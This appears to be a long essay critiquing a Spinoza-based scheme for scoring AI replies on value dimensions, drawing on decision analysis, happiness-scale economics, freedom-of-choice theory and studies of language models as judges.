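The author's defence is that the second step compares how well each action's negatives fit the nature of the person affected, and so doesn't trade a root failure for a downstream gain. On this view, redirection's −1 reflects what the mother can no longer do, not a fault in how her son treats her. The defence has some merit, since a nurse who doesn't talk an unconscious patient through the treatment options isn't showing contempt for the patient's reason. The priority could still apply in full to a son who brushed off a healthy mother because he found the conversation tiresome.

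But if the −1 isn't the kind of failure that the priority is about, it's hard to see why the score is negative. The author keeps Relational in the profile because dropping it would treat damaged capacity as a reason to exclude someone from moral consideration. A score of 0 would avoid that too, since it would keep her on the scale and record that the action neither engages nor slights her reason. Alternatively, the author could keep the −1 and accept that the priority is a strong presumption, which good enough facts about a situation can defeat. That rule would be sensible, but weaker than the one the author describes, and it would need some account of which facts are good enough.

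The author also justifies redirection partly by saying that its root failure is small, but the first step ruled out appeals to the size of a score. In the poker scenario, a −1 on Relational counted as a categorical failure despite being small, although an all-positive reply was available there.

According to the author, the flagged judgment could coherently go the other way, and a reviewer who thought that Relational had stopped applying to the mother could recommend the truth, but the rule gives a different result. Without the Relational column, redirection scores (1, 2, 1) and truth scores (2, −3, 0), so redirection is all-positive and wins outright under the second case. The reviewer who would choose truth is one who thinks that deceiving the mother wrongs her whatever the state of her memory.

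A better option may also be missing. The author says that further candidates, such as telling the truth at another time or in another context, reduce to the two already considered. But the son could ask his mother what she misses about her husband, or how they met, without breaking the news again or telling her anything false. If this option matched redirection on the other dimensions and scored +1 on Relational, its profile would be (1, 2, 1, 1). It would then dominate redirection and beat truth under the second case without the disputed steps.

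### Weights as exchange rates

The equal-weight sum agrees with the author's recommendation, but only for some weights. Redirection is 5 steps ahead on valence and 1 step ahead on Freedom, and truth is 1 step ahead on source and 3 steps ahead on Relational. Write w for the weight of a dimension. Redirection then has the higher weighted sum if

5 × w(valence) + w(freedom) > w(source) + 3 × w(relational)

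With equal weights, redirection leads 6 to 4. Doubling the weight of Relational puts truth ahead 7 to 6, while doubling any one of the other three weights leaves redirection ahead. If source and Freedom have the same weight, they cancel out, and redirection wins whenever one step of valence is worth more than three fifths of a step of Relational.

The weights in such a sum work as exchange rates between steps on different dimensions, but people often set them by asking how important each value is in general. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing about the choice between engineering designs, stress that a weight depends on both an attribute's importance and the range over which it varies. They say that many analysts who don't know the underlying mathematics go by importance alone. Someone buying a house may care about price more than anything else, but if all the houses on their list cost within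 a hundred pounds of one another, price should hardly affect the choice.

*Swing weighting* is the standard answer to this. The assessor imagines an action with the worst score on every dimension and picks the one dimension they would most like to raise from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points. The assessor then rates the other swings against it, so a swing half as valuable gets 50. Dividing each dimension's points by the number of steps in its range gives its weight per step.

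The ranges in *Spinozist Value Graph* have 4 steps for source, 6 each for valence and Freedom, and 5 for Relational. Suppose an assessor gives 100 points to the full swing on Relational, 60 each to valence and Freedom, and 40 to source. The weight per step is then 20 for Relational and 10 for each of the other dimensions. This is the doubled Relational weight from above, so truth wins. If the assessor gives Relational 50 points instead, all the weights are equal and redirection wins. The result changes when Relational gets about 83 points. Because the ranges are unequal, equal weights per step make the full swing on valence worth one and a half times the full swing on source.

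Swing weighting requires exact trade-offs, which decision-makers often struggle to state, as Danielson notes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*. The paper surveys methods that generate plausible weights from less information. A simple method of this type needs only a ranking. If the assessor ranks Relational first, then valence, source and Freedom, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Even this result depends on the ranges. An assessor who applies the weights to single steps finds that redirection wins by 16 to 14. An assessor who applies them to whole swings has to divide them by 5, 6, 4 and 6 steps, and finds that truth wins by 2.9 to about 2.7. The two assessors rank the values identically and differ only in whether they are ranking single steps or whole swings.

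The assessor could instead compare only the swings between the two actual actions, judging whether sparing the mother her grief, with a small gain in freedom, is worth more than treating her as a rational being and acting from a slightly more active source. This makes the trade-off explicit, but it is mostly the son's original dilemma in clearer terms, without the numbers. Swing weighting is more useful with many options, because the assessor can apply the same rates to all of them.

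In *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, the Government Analysis Function tells British civil servants to check for dominance before they set weights, and to test the result's sensitivity after they calculate the totals. The sensitivity test would be more useful to the son than the totals. From a result such as "redirection, unless a step of respect is worth more than about one and two thirds steps of comfort", he could see what he would have to believe to choose otherwise, at least if the steps are equal.

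### Replacing 2 with 5

Nothing in the scenario shows that the steps are equal, since the labels "weak", "moderate" and "strong" give only an order. Replace every 2 in the table with 5 and leave the other numbers alone:

| | Source | Valence | Freedom | Relational | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | +5 | −3 | 0 | +5 | 7 |
| Gentle redirection | +1 | +5 | +1 | −1 | 6 |

Truth now has the higher sum, although every column has the same order, zero hasn't moved and no score has changed sign. (On the scales that reach +3, that score would also have to rise above 5 to preserve the order, but neither action has one.) The reversal happens because truth has two scores of 2 and redirection has only one. If 2 becomes x, the sums are 2x − 3 for truth and x + 1 for redirection, so truth has the higher sum when x is greater than 4.

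A defender of adding could object that this relabelling is contrived, because a moderate good now adds 5 while a strong harm still subtracts only 3. If the harms are stretched in the same way, so that −2 becomes −5 and −3 becomes −6, the sums are 4 and 6, and redirection again has the higher sum.

The objection generalizes. If "weak", "moderate" and "strong" mean the same amount on every dimension, for harms as well as goods, and these amounts increase in that order, then redirection has the higher sum however unequal the steps are. Both actions have a moderate good, so these cancel. The rest of truth's sum is negative, because its strong harm exceeds its other moderate good, while the rest of redirection's sum is positive, because it has two weak goods and only one weak harm.

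So the equal-weight result is more robust in this case than the reversal suggests. But the argument replaces the assumption of equal steps with another strong assumption, that a weak failure on Relational is no worse than a weak failure on valence. Someone who thinks that even mildly deceiving one's mother is serious will reject that assumption, and the scores provide no reason to accept it.

### What each rule requires

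A rule may need information that the scores don't contain. Economists met the same problem when combining several people's rankings into one. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing this can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to use richer information than separate orderings, including comparisons of one person's well-being with another's. The equivalent for a value profile is a scale shared by its dimensions.

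The rule that compares worst scores needs a scale shared across dimensions, but only for the order of the scores. If we renumber only Relational, so that −1, −2 and −3 become −4, −5 and −6, redirection's worst score becomes −4 while truth's stays at −3, and truth wins. The result can't change this way if all four dimensions have to use the same new numbers.

Ranking two actions by a weighted sum does not require a fixed zero. Adding 10 to both actions' valence scores raises both sums by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The proposal's first step does depend on where zero lies. If the neutral point on Relational were one step lower, redirection's −1 would become 0 and there would be no root failure. *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* (2001) shows that adding a zero to otherwise ordinal scales also opens some limited ways around Arrow's theorem.

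The dimensions may also have different kinds of scale. The son could perhaps measure his mother's distress fairly finely, by how long and how often she cries, but he can rank respect for her reason only as "more" or "less". Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that no rule for combining such mixed scales can meet a set of plausible conditions. They reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits aggregation, so overall judgments may still be possible. But they don't offer a method for making them, and treating every dimension as merely ordinal would discard the son's finer knowledge of his mother's distress.

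The table below assumes that each dimension has its own ordinal scale.

| Rule | Does its result survive relabelling within each dimension? | Does it need a shared scale? | Does it need a fixed zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted sum, including equal weights | No, it needs equal steps | Yes, or weights that serve as exchange rates | No |
| Lexicographic rule | Yes | No, but it needs a ranking of the dimensions | No |
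| Counting dimensions won | Yes | No | No |
| Best worst score | No | Yes, for order only | No |
| The proposal's first step | Yes, if zero stays in place | No, but it needs the split into root and downstream | Yes |

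## Putting numbers on feeling and on freedom

Economists have studied survey answers about happiness for more than fifty years and have a great deal of data. Since at least 1990 they have also had a formal way, backed by a theorem, to rank how much freedom people have based on the options open to them. Both fields bear on what a score like +2 can record about joy or freedom, though neither was developed to score AI replies.

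### Two groups that change places

A happiness survey usually asks one question and offers a short scale of answers. Some let people choose between "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Others ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, as Britain's Office for National Statistics does with hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers then number the answers and compare the averages of different groups.

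*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) separates three doubts about this practice. The question may not capture happiness at all, two people may mean different things by "6 out of 10", and the step from 6 to 7 may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. The third doubt, the equal-steps problem, also applies to value profiles and has caused the sharpest dispute.

The economists Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that such surveys can hardly ever show which of two groups is happier on average. An invented example shows the basic difficulty. Ten nurses on a day shift and ten on a night shift answer the question with three options:

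| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with 1, 2, 3 | Average with 1, 2.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Night shift | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With the usual numbers, the night shift is happier. But "pretty happy" may be closer to "very happy" than to "not too happy", and any number above 2.2 for the middle answer puts the day shift ahead. Changing that number keeps the answers in the same order, so it is consistent with the nurses' answers.

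Some comparisons come out the same under any renumbering. If the four unhappy night nurses had answered "pretty happy" instead, no renumbering could put the day shift ahead, because every night nurse would be at least as happy as every day nurse. In the original example, the night shift has more people at the top and more at the bottom, so the result depends on how large the lower gap is compared with the upper one.

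Comparing each shift's median (the middle nurse's answer) would also avoid the problem, since relabelling can't change which median is higher. The night shift's median is "very happy" and the day shift's is "pretty happy". But the night shift's median would be the same if all four unhappy nurses were pretty happy, so comparing medians leaves out the people a hospital should worry about most.

Bond and Lang argue that whatever numbers are assigned to the answers, people who tick the same box can still differ in how happy they are, and the survey doesn't record that difference. In nine prominent areas of happiness research, they find that the data don't meet the conditions for ranking groups without extra assumptions.

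Researchers usually also assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and that people choose an answer according to which cut-off points their happiness falls between. Statisticians call this an *ordered probit* model. If the two curves are equally wide, the group with the higher average stays ahead however one stretches the scale. Bond and Lang point out that if the widths differ at all, some stretching reverses the ranking.

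Suppose group A has an average happiness of 1 and a variance of 1, while group B has an average of 0 and a variance of 2. (Variance measures how spread out a group is.) Now replace every level of happiness h by e^(ch), where c is a positive number. This preserves the order but stretches the top of the scale. In a group with average μ and variance σ², the new average is

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

For A this is exp(c + c²/2) and for B it is exp(c²), so B is ahead whenever c exceeds 2. More people are extremely happy in B, and the new scale then gives them enough weight to make up for B's lower starting average. If the more spread-out group had started ahead, stretching the bottom of the scale would also reverse the ranking.

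But when c is 2, each unit of happiness counts for more than seven times as much as the unit below it. Few people would describe their own use of a happiness scale that way. Bond and Lang's critics accept that reversals are possible but ask how strange a scale has to be to produce one.

### How uneven the steps are

Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how unequal the gaps between neighbouring answers are. They express each gap as a share of the whole scale, take the standard deviation of these shares and divide it by its largest possible value. The result, C, is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. In the nurses' example, the two shifts tie when "pretty happy" counts as 2.2. The gaps are then 60% and 40% of the scale, so C is 0.2.

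To find out which values of C are realistic, they surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States in April 2026. Each person rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then placed a slider for each number on a line so that the distances matched how they had understood the scale. All the sliders except the two at the ends started in random places, so nobody got equal steps by default. Participants also had to reproduce an uneven scale to show that they understood the task.

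Among those who passed the checks, the average C was 0.174, after a correction for people who hadn't moved the sliders far enough. About 36% said they wanted equal steps, about another third had a C below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave somewhat lower figures, such as an average of about 0.14 when people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units.

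Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly uneven, which seems fair for a scale that people use without instructions. But sliders left in their random positions would have averaged a C of about 0.3, so the typical result is less than halfway from random spacing to equal spacing. Some of the unevenness may come from the task, which Kaiser and Lepinteur admit is demanding.

They then reran the analyses in 73 economics papers, which contain more than 28,000 estimates of how something affects wellbeing. If any relabelling is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to make people happier now seems to make them less happy. If C stays within its realistic range, up to about 0.2, the share falls to 25%. Most of these estimates are for background variables that the papers never printed. Among the estimates that the papers' conclusions rely on, hardly any that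 were statistically significant at the 5% level can change sign within that range.

They also tested the worry about people who tick the same box by asking about life satisfaction on both a continuous scale and a discrete one. The two gave almost identical results.

This is a strong reply to Bond and Lang on the direction of an effect. In a sample of 1.2 million Americans, no relabelling could make unemployment look good for life satisfaction. The reply is weaker on the size of effects. With equal steps, the same data imply that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for the effect of unemployment. With a C of up to 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

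Weighted sums of value scores depend on trade-offs of this kind. The totals in the dementia case are also about as fragile as the nurses' averages. Redirection leads truth by two points, but both actions total 4 if the scores from −3 to +3 are replaced with −4, −3, −2, 0, 1, 4 and 6. This is the least uneven scale on which they tie, and its C of 0.2 is at the edge of the range that Kaiser and Lepinteur consider realistic.

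That range comes from life satisfaction, which people can judge from long experience. Scales for more abstract judgments might be less even. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that some relabelling could reverse 41% of estimates about wellbeing in leading economics journals, compared with 58% for trust and 56% for attitudes to risk. These figures reflect the data as well as the scales, but they are no reason to expect a score for "moderately active" to do better than one for happiness.

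### One person's scale and its zero

An average over a thousand people can hide large differences between them. A value profile often comes from a single assessor, so it matters whether the steps on that assessor's scale are equal.

*Measuring the intensity of emotions* reports a stricter test of individuals. Researchers had each participant compare the intensities of their feelings, used those comparisons to build an equal-step scale, and then compared the scale with the participant's direct ratings. Among people for whom the constructed scale worked, only 44% gave direct ratings of pleasure that also passed the test for equal steps, and 23% did so for disgust.

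The direct ratings were still a decent approximation on average, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the two scales for both emotions. But for disgust, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.96 across people, so some people's direct ratings were a poor guide to the constructed scale. We can't tell from an assessor's scores alone whether that assessor's ratings are reliable.

Surveys also show why it matters what zero means. The Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, asked 128 people where on a scale from 0 to 10 they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with their lives. The average answer was 5.3. It also asked at what level of life satisfaction they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead, and the average answer was 1.3. The sample was small, but the two answers are far apart, and either could reasonably count as a neutral point.

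Valence scores are similarly ambiguous. If a reply raises a grieving user from 2 to 3 out of 10, an assessor scoring the change would give it a positive score, while one scoring how the user feels afterwards would give it a negative score. Under the three-case rule in the Spinoza-based proposal, this difference could decide whether the reply counts as all-positive, even if the two assessors agree completely about the user.

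### What a rating predicts

A scale can have uneven steps and still carry useful information. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested this by checking whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going into hospital within the following year. They used roughly 700,000 observations from annual surveys in Germany, Britain and Australia, covering between 20 and 34 years. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 in Britain and from 0 to 10 elsewhere.

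They compared two statistical models for each outcome. One used the single satisfaction rating, and the other used a set of facts such as income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The table gives the share of variation that each model explained (the adjusted R²), with the rating first:

| | Germany | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
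| Separating | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changing jobs | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
| Going into hospital | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

The single rating did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons, though most of the differences are small. Both models also accounted for age, the survey year and each person's average tendency to leave, so a figure of 0.177 doesn't mean that the rating alone explains 17.7% of who moves house. Still, it is impressive that one number with no unit predicts as well as a whole set of facts about someone's life.

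The result is least convincing for hospital stays, because the facts in the second model didn't include objective measures of health, and a doctor or relative, rather than the patient, may decide that the patient should go into hospital.

Kaiser and Oswald also found that the chance of leaving fell fairly steadily with each step up the satisfaction scale. The lines curved a little, but allowing for the curve hardly improved the predictions. This is some evidence that the steps are roughly equal, but it isn't conclusive. If people become much more likely to quit once they are very unhappy, uneven steps could still make the lines look straight.

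These ratings also differ a lot from a valence score for an AI reply. Survey respondents rated parts of their own lives that they knew well, and their ratings predicted their own behaviour. Someone who gives a reply +2 on valence is guessing how another person will feel. A comparable test would check whether users who received replies scored +2 later felt or acted differently from those who received replies scored +1.

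### Why three axioms lead to counting

Freedom seems easier to put a number on, because options can simply be listed. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting them follows from three conditions on how to compare sets of options:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the bus has as little choice as someone who can only take the train.
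- *Strict monotonicity*: two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. If they tied before, they still tie, and if one was ahead, it stays ahead.

If rankings are also consistent, so that two sets which tie with a third tie with each other, then only the number of options can matter, even though each condition looks modest by itself.

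The proof starts by showing that all pairs tie. The first condition makes {bus} tie with {bicycle}. By independence, adding the train to both preserves the tie, so {bus, train} ties with {bicycle, train}. The first condition also makes {train} tie with {car}, and adding the bicycle to both makes {bicycle, train} tie with {bicycle, car}. So {bus, train} ties with {bicycle, car}, although the two pairs share no option.

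The next step shows that larger sets offer more freedom. By strict monotonicity, {bus, train} ranks above {bus}. All single options tie, so any pair ranks above any single option. Adding the car to both {bus, train} and {bus} preserves their order, so {bus, train, car} ranks above {bus, car}. All pairs tie, so any set of three ranks above any pair. Repeating these steps ranks every finite set by its size.

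The theorem only gives an order. Three options offer more freedom than two, but the proof doesn't show that the third option adds as much as the second did. The numbers 1, 5 and 6 would satisfy all three conditions just as well as the counts 1, 2 and 3. So even where the number comes from counting real things, it measures freedom only on an ordinal scale.

### Ten ways of walking to work

The standard objection to counting options is that near-identical ones add very little freedom. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare a person who has ten ways of walking to work with one who can either walk or cycle. The second person has fewer options but arguably more freedom of choice.

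Independence fails here. A person who can only walk along the north side of a road ties on freedom with a person who can only cycle. If both gain the option of walking along the south side, independence requires them to tie again, even though one can now choose only which pavement to use and the other can choose between walking and cycling.

One response is to group similar options and count the groups. The ten walks then count as one, and walking and cycling count as two. This gives the answer most people want, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar. All ten walks may be the same to a commuter in a hurry, but they differ to someone who is afraid of an unlit path.

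A second objection, made by the economist Amartya Sen, is that freedom also depends on how good the options are. Under the first condition, a person who can only do a job they love is no freer than a person who can only do a job they hate. Pattanaik and Xu could correctly reply that neither has any choice. But adding several terrible jobs to a list of options makes it longer without giving anyone much more freedom.

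The simplest way to include value is to judge a set of options by the best one. By this measure, a person who can take only their favourite job counts as just as free as one who can choose between that job and twenty others. This leaves out the value of choosing, and the value of keeping options open for someone who may want something different next year. Fayard and colleagues trace the second consideration to the economist David Kreps.

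Their own proposal is a compromise. They describe each option by how well the person would do on several dimensions of welfare, and discard the options that others dominate. For example, being able to hop to work on one leg adds nothing for someone who can walk. They then assign values to the remaining options and use an adjustable function to set how much the less valuable ones count. At one extreme only the best option matters, while at the other the richness of the choice matters too.

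This handles both objections better than counting does. However, the function uses the sizes of the values as well as their order, so taking those values from a short rating scale brings back the problem of unequal steps. The adjustable function also needs a setting, and people will disagree about how much a second-best option is worth to someone who will probably never use it.

### The same word, different integers

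Counting options is closest to measuring what philosophers call *negative freedom*, the absence of interference. Fayard and colleagues use *positive freedom* to describe whether people have real opportunities to achieve things they value. Spinoza used freedom to mean self-determination, so in his sense a person who has one option and sees clearly why it is right may be freer than someone who picks from twenty on impulse.

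*Beyond Risk* (Fourie, 2025) uses freedom to assess how AI systems affect society. It starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that people should use their own reason without relying on someone else's guidance, which is closer to Spinoza than counting is. But Fourie then develops freedom as capability and opportunity, and assesses both with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are aims for whole countries. An AI system could do well by that standard without making a particular user any better able to think through a decision.

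For an invented example of how much this matters, suppose a user asks an AI assistant where to put their pension savings. The assistant could list twelve funds that all track the same share index. It could explain how charges reduce savings over thirty years, then name one of those twelve funds and a bond fund. Or it could simply tell the user to buy one particular index fund. Suppose that this fund is the best choice for the user and that all three replies include it. An assessor might score the replies on freedom as follows:

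| What "freedom" means | List of twelve | Explanation and two funds | One recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| Number of different kinds of option | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Value of the best option | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Acting from one's own understanding | 0 | +2 | −1 |

The explanation gets +2 in every row, but it loses the comparison in the first, ties in the third and wins in the other two. A reader who saw only "freedom +2" in its profile couldn't tell which comparison the assessor had in mind.

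The worked scenarios in the Spinoza-based proposal depend on its own sense of freedom in the same way. In the job-offers scenario, the highest-scoring reply leads only on Freedom. But the user has two offers whichever reply the assistant sends, so the replies would tie if freedom were measured by counting options. In the poker scenario, the paragraph of concern gets −1 on Freedom even though it removes no options, since the user still gets the spreadsheet and can still quit the software job.

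jeff h 1 could fairly answer that the proposal defines freedom as self-determination, so an assessor who counts options has misread it. But the score itself doesn't carry the definition. An assessor who slips into the everyday meaning, in which a longer list is more freedom, will produce a profile that looks exactly like the others.

### What "freedom +2" can carry

The happiness research gives some support to using such a score. People can rate their feelings on a short scale consistently enough for the numbers to predict behaviour, and for most people the steps aren't wildly uneven. This makes it reasonable to trust a clear difference between scores, especially if several assessors agree on it. But it gives little support to an exchange rate such as "two steps of freedom make up for one step of sadness", because small changes in the scale can change the trade-offs a lot. The evidence is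 also about people rating their own feelings, so it would extend to freedom only if assessors showed they could use a freedom scale in a similar way.

Unlike happiness scales, the counting theorem gives a number that two people can check by going through the same list. If "+2" meant "two more options than before", they could settle a disagreement about it, provided they agreed on which options were really different. They still couldn't conclude that the change was worth twice as much as "+1", or that the user had gained anything worth having.

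Neither method measures freedom in Spinoza's sense. An assessor could get closer by waiting a week and then asking the user with the pension savings to explain the choice of fund in their own words. Someone who can say why charges matter has probably gained more self-determination than someone who can only repeat the recommendation. A "+2" would then refer to something specific, though it would still be a rank and not an amount.

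Bond told Paul (2019), a writer for Purdue University's news service, that it is better to use measures that take many things into account than to rely on one, but that people find a single summary score "really seductive". Keeping freedom and joy in separate columns helps readers avoid that temptation better than giving a total does, as long as the profile also explains what the numbers in each column mean.

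## Language models as scorers of values

An AI system that compares its replies by value profiles would use a language model to assign the scores, perhaps for several candidate replies before every message. A few research systems already work this way. Many more experiments have tested language models as *judges*, which mark essays, summaries or chatbot answers against a *rubric*, a written description of what each score means. Most of those experiments don't involve moral values, so they provide only indirect evidence about value profiles.

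### How ValuePilot turns scores into a choice

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ranks actions in household situations according to what a particular person values. It uses six values: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. An action's score on each value runs from −1 (strongly against it) through 0 (neutral or irrelevant) to +1 (strongly in line with it), and fractions are allowed.

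The scores originally came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote the scenarios, proposed ten actions for each and scored them. In a separate session, GPT-4 inferred from the text alone which values were at stake, and the researchers discarded cases where its answer didn't match the intended values. Four people then reviewed the rest, which left 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions.

Luo and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the *value assessment network*, to predict these scores from the text. On test scenarios, 66.7% of its scores were within 0.2 of the dataset's, and its average error was 0.19. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of four general-purpose language models, 51.6% of scores were within 0.2 and the average error was 0.24. An error of 0.19 would be equivalent to a little over half a step on a scale from −3 to +3.

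The comparison favours the network because it was trained on GPT-4's scores and the other models were not. It also measures agreement with GPT-4's human-reviewed scores rather than with scores that people assigned independently. If GPT-4 tends to underrate intimacy, a network that copies this tendency will do well on the test.

The user's preferences enter next. Each user rates the importance of the six values from 0 to 1, and the system puts each rating p through an S-shaped curve:

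p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5)))

This pushes ratings toward the extremes, on the grounds that people give moderate answers even when they feel strongly. If a user rates curiosity 0.3 and fairness 0.7, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88, so fairness counts more than seven times as much as curiosity instead of a little over twice as much.

The system then adjusts the action's score ρ on each value:

r = 0.3 × (1 − | |ρ| − p′ |) + 0.7 × ρ

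The first part rewards a match between how strongly the action bears on a value and how much the user cares about it, but it ignores the sign of the score. For the users who care most about safety (p′ = 1), an action with +1 on safety keeps its score of 1, while an action with −1 gets −0.4, so the harm counts for less than half as much as the equivalent good. The adjustment never changes the order of the scores on a value, so it would not affect a lexicographic rule, but it does affect any rule that adds scores.

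The system multiplies each score by a factor between 0.5 and about 0.73, depending on how much the value matters in the scenario, then ranks the actions with PROMETHEE. For each pair of actions, it converts the difference in scores on each value into a degree of preference between 0 and 1, weights these preferences by p′, and adds them up across values. An action's final score is its average preference over the other actions minus their average preference over it. The curve that converts differences into preferences is nearly straight over the differences that can occur here, so the result should be close to a weighted sum, in which a high score on one value can offset a low score on another.

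### What the ValuePilot experiments found

Forty people, just over half of them students, rated the six values and then ranked the possible actions in 11 household scenarios. ValuePilot and seven language models predicted each person's rankings from that person's ratings. The language models also received definitions of the values and two participants' answers as examples.

One measure was how often the system's first choice matched the person's. The other was overlap, the share of actions that appear in both the person's and the system's top one, top two, top three and so on, averaged over all these list lengths.

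| | Overlap | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, the best of the language models | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| ValuePilot without the scenario's relevance | 70.0% | 43.6% |
| ValuePilot without the user's preferences | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| The actions' value scores only | 60.2% | 32.3% |

It's impressive that a network small enough to train on one graphics card in about 15 minutes did better than GPT-5. But the overlap figures are less impressive than they look. Both lists contain all the actions, so they always match completely at the last depth, and a random order of n actions averages (n + 1)/(2n), which is 60% for five actions and 55% for ten. The value scores alone may therefore have done little better than chance on this measure, and most of the improvement came from asking people what they cared about.

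ValuePilot's lead over GPT-5 on first choices is also less certain than it looks, because the reported margins of error nearly overlap (ValuePilot's range starts at 42.1% and GPT-5's ends at 41.8%). Participants were also told to rank the actions by their own value ratings, which is roughly how the system ranks them. Luo and colleagues chose the 0.3 in their formula after a search that included comparisons with human choices. If those choices came from the same 40 people, the results somewhat overstate how well the system matches human choices.

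The ValuePilot paper also compares other ranking methods on the same task. The analytic hierarchy process, which usually ends in a weighted sum, reached an overlap of 72.9%, about the same as PROMETHEE. Two others reached only 67.1% and 68.2%, so the choice of ranking method can change the overlap by more than ValuePilot's lead over GPT-5.

A second system, from Abbo and Belpaeme's *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), uses a trained classifier to label a text −1, 0 or +1 on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. On a labelled test set, the classifier got an F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds, and 1 is perfect. Accuracy was 82% for conformity but only 51% for security and 52% for self-direction, the value closest to freedom.

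They then used this classifier to measure whether a prompt could make a language model express each value. The largest improvement was on self-direction, from 0.39 to 0.85. The classifier was wrong almost half the time on this value, though the prompt may well have worked.

### Agreement with people and across runs

The most detailed evidence on language models as judges comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays.

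On the Brazilian essays, the models' marks correlated with the human marks at 0.47 to 0.56. Quadratically weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more heavily, was between 0.18 and 0.38. Human markers don't fully agree with each other either. On the English essays, two trained markers' marks correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, and the best models' marks correlated with those of one of the two at 0.51 to 0.69.

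The bigger problem was severity. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 points below, although the two ranked essays about equally well. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because subtracting 200 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged.

On a scale from −3 to +3, a gap of 219 points would be about 1.3 steps. This wouldn't matter much when the same model scores two replies for comparison, since both would lose about the same amount. But it could change the result of a rule that depends on the sign of a score, such as the three-case rule in the Spinoza-based proposal, because there could be an all-positive reply under one model's scores and none under another's.

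Each model's marks were usually consistent from one run to the next. Sunkavalli measured dependability, roughly the share of the variation in a model's marks that would recur if it marked the essays again. Nine of the 12 models reached 0.80 with a single run, and the others needed two. Averaging more runs made the marks steadier but didn't correct their severity.

Updates to a model did change its marks. The average fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. An update can therefore make old and new profiles incomparable, as can the changed score labels in the Spinoza-based proposal. Correcting each model's average with 100 human-marked essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160, so severity explained only part of the error.

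### Same meaning, different numbers

A judge that follows a rubric's words should reach the same verdict whichever numbers stand for them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the scale so that 1, not 5, meant "excellent". They then converted the reversed scores back and counted how many exactly matched the originals.

Since models don't always repeat their own scores, the researchers also ran the original rubric twice. The table gives the results for four of their seven models on a set of summaries:

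| Model | Original rubric, run twice | Original against reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 75.5% |

Gemma's scores were the most consistent when nothing changed, but reversing the scale lowered its agreement by 17 percentage points, compared with about 4 for GPT-5.4. A model with a high repeat rate can therefore still be strongly biased toward particular numbers. Reversal reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven models and five sets of tasks.

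The effect was smallest on average for criteria that a model could check against a source, such as whether a response sticks to the material provided. It was larger for judgments that depend on understanding what people think and feel, which is discouraging for scores on affect and relationship. Kim and colleagues offer this pattern only as a hypothesis, and safety did not fit it, since it was badly affected despite fairly explicit criteria. Averaging the original and reversed scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually only slightly, and took twice the computation.

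The wording of a rubric can also change which models score more harshly than others. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the ranking of models from lenient to harsh stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's τ = 0.89) but not in English (τ = 0.56), where only about 78% of pairs of models kept their order.

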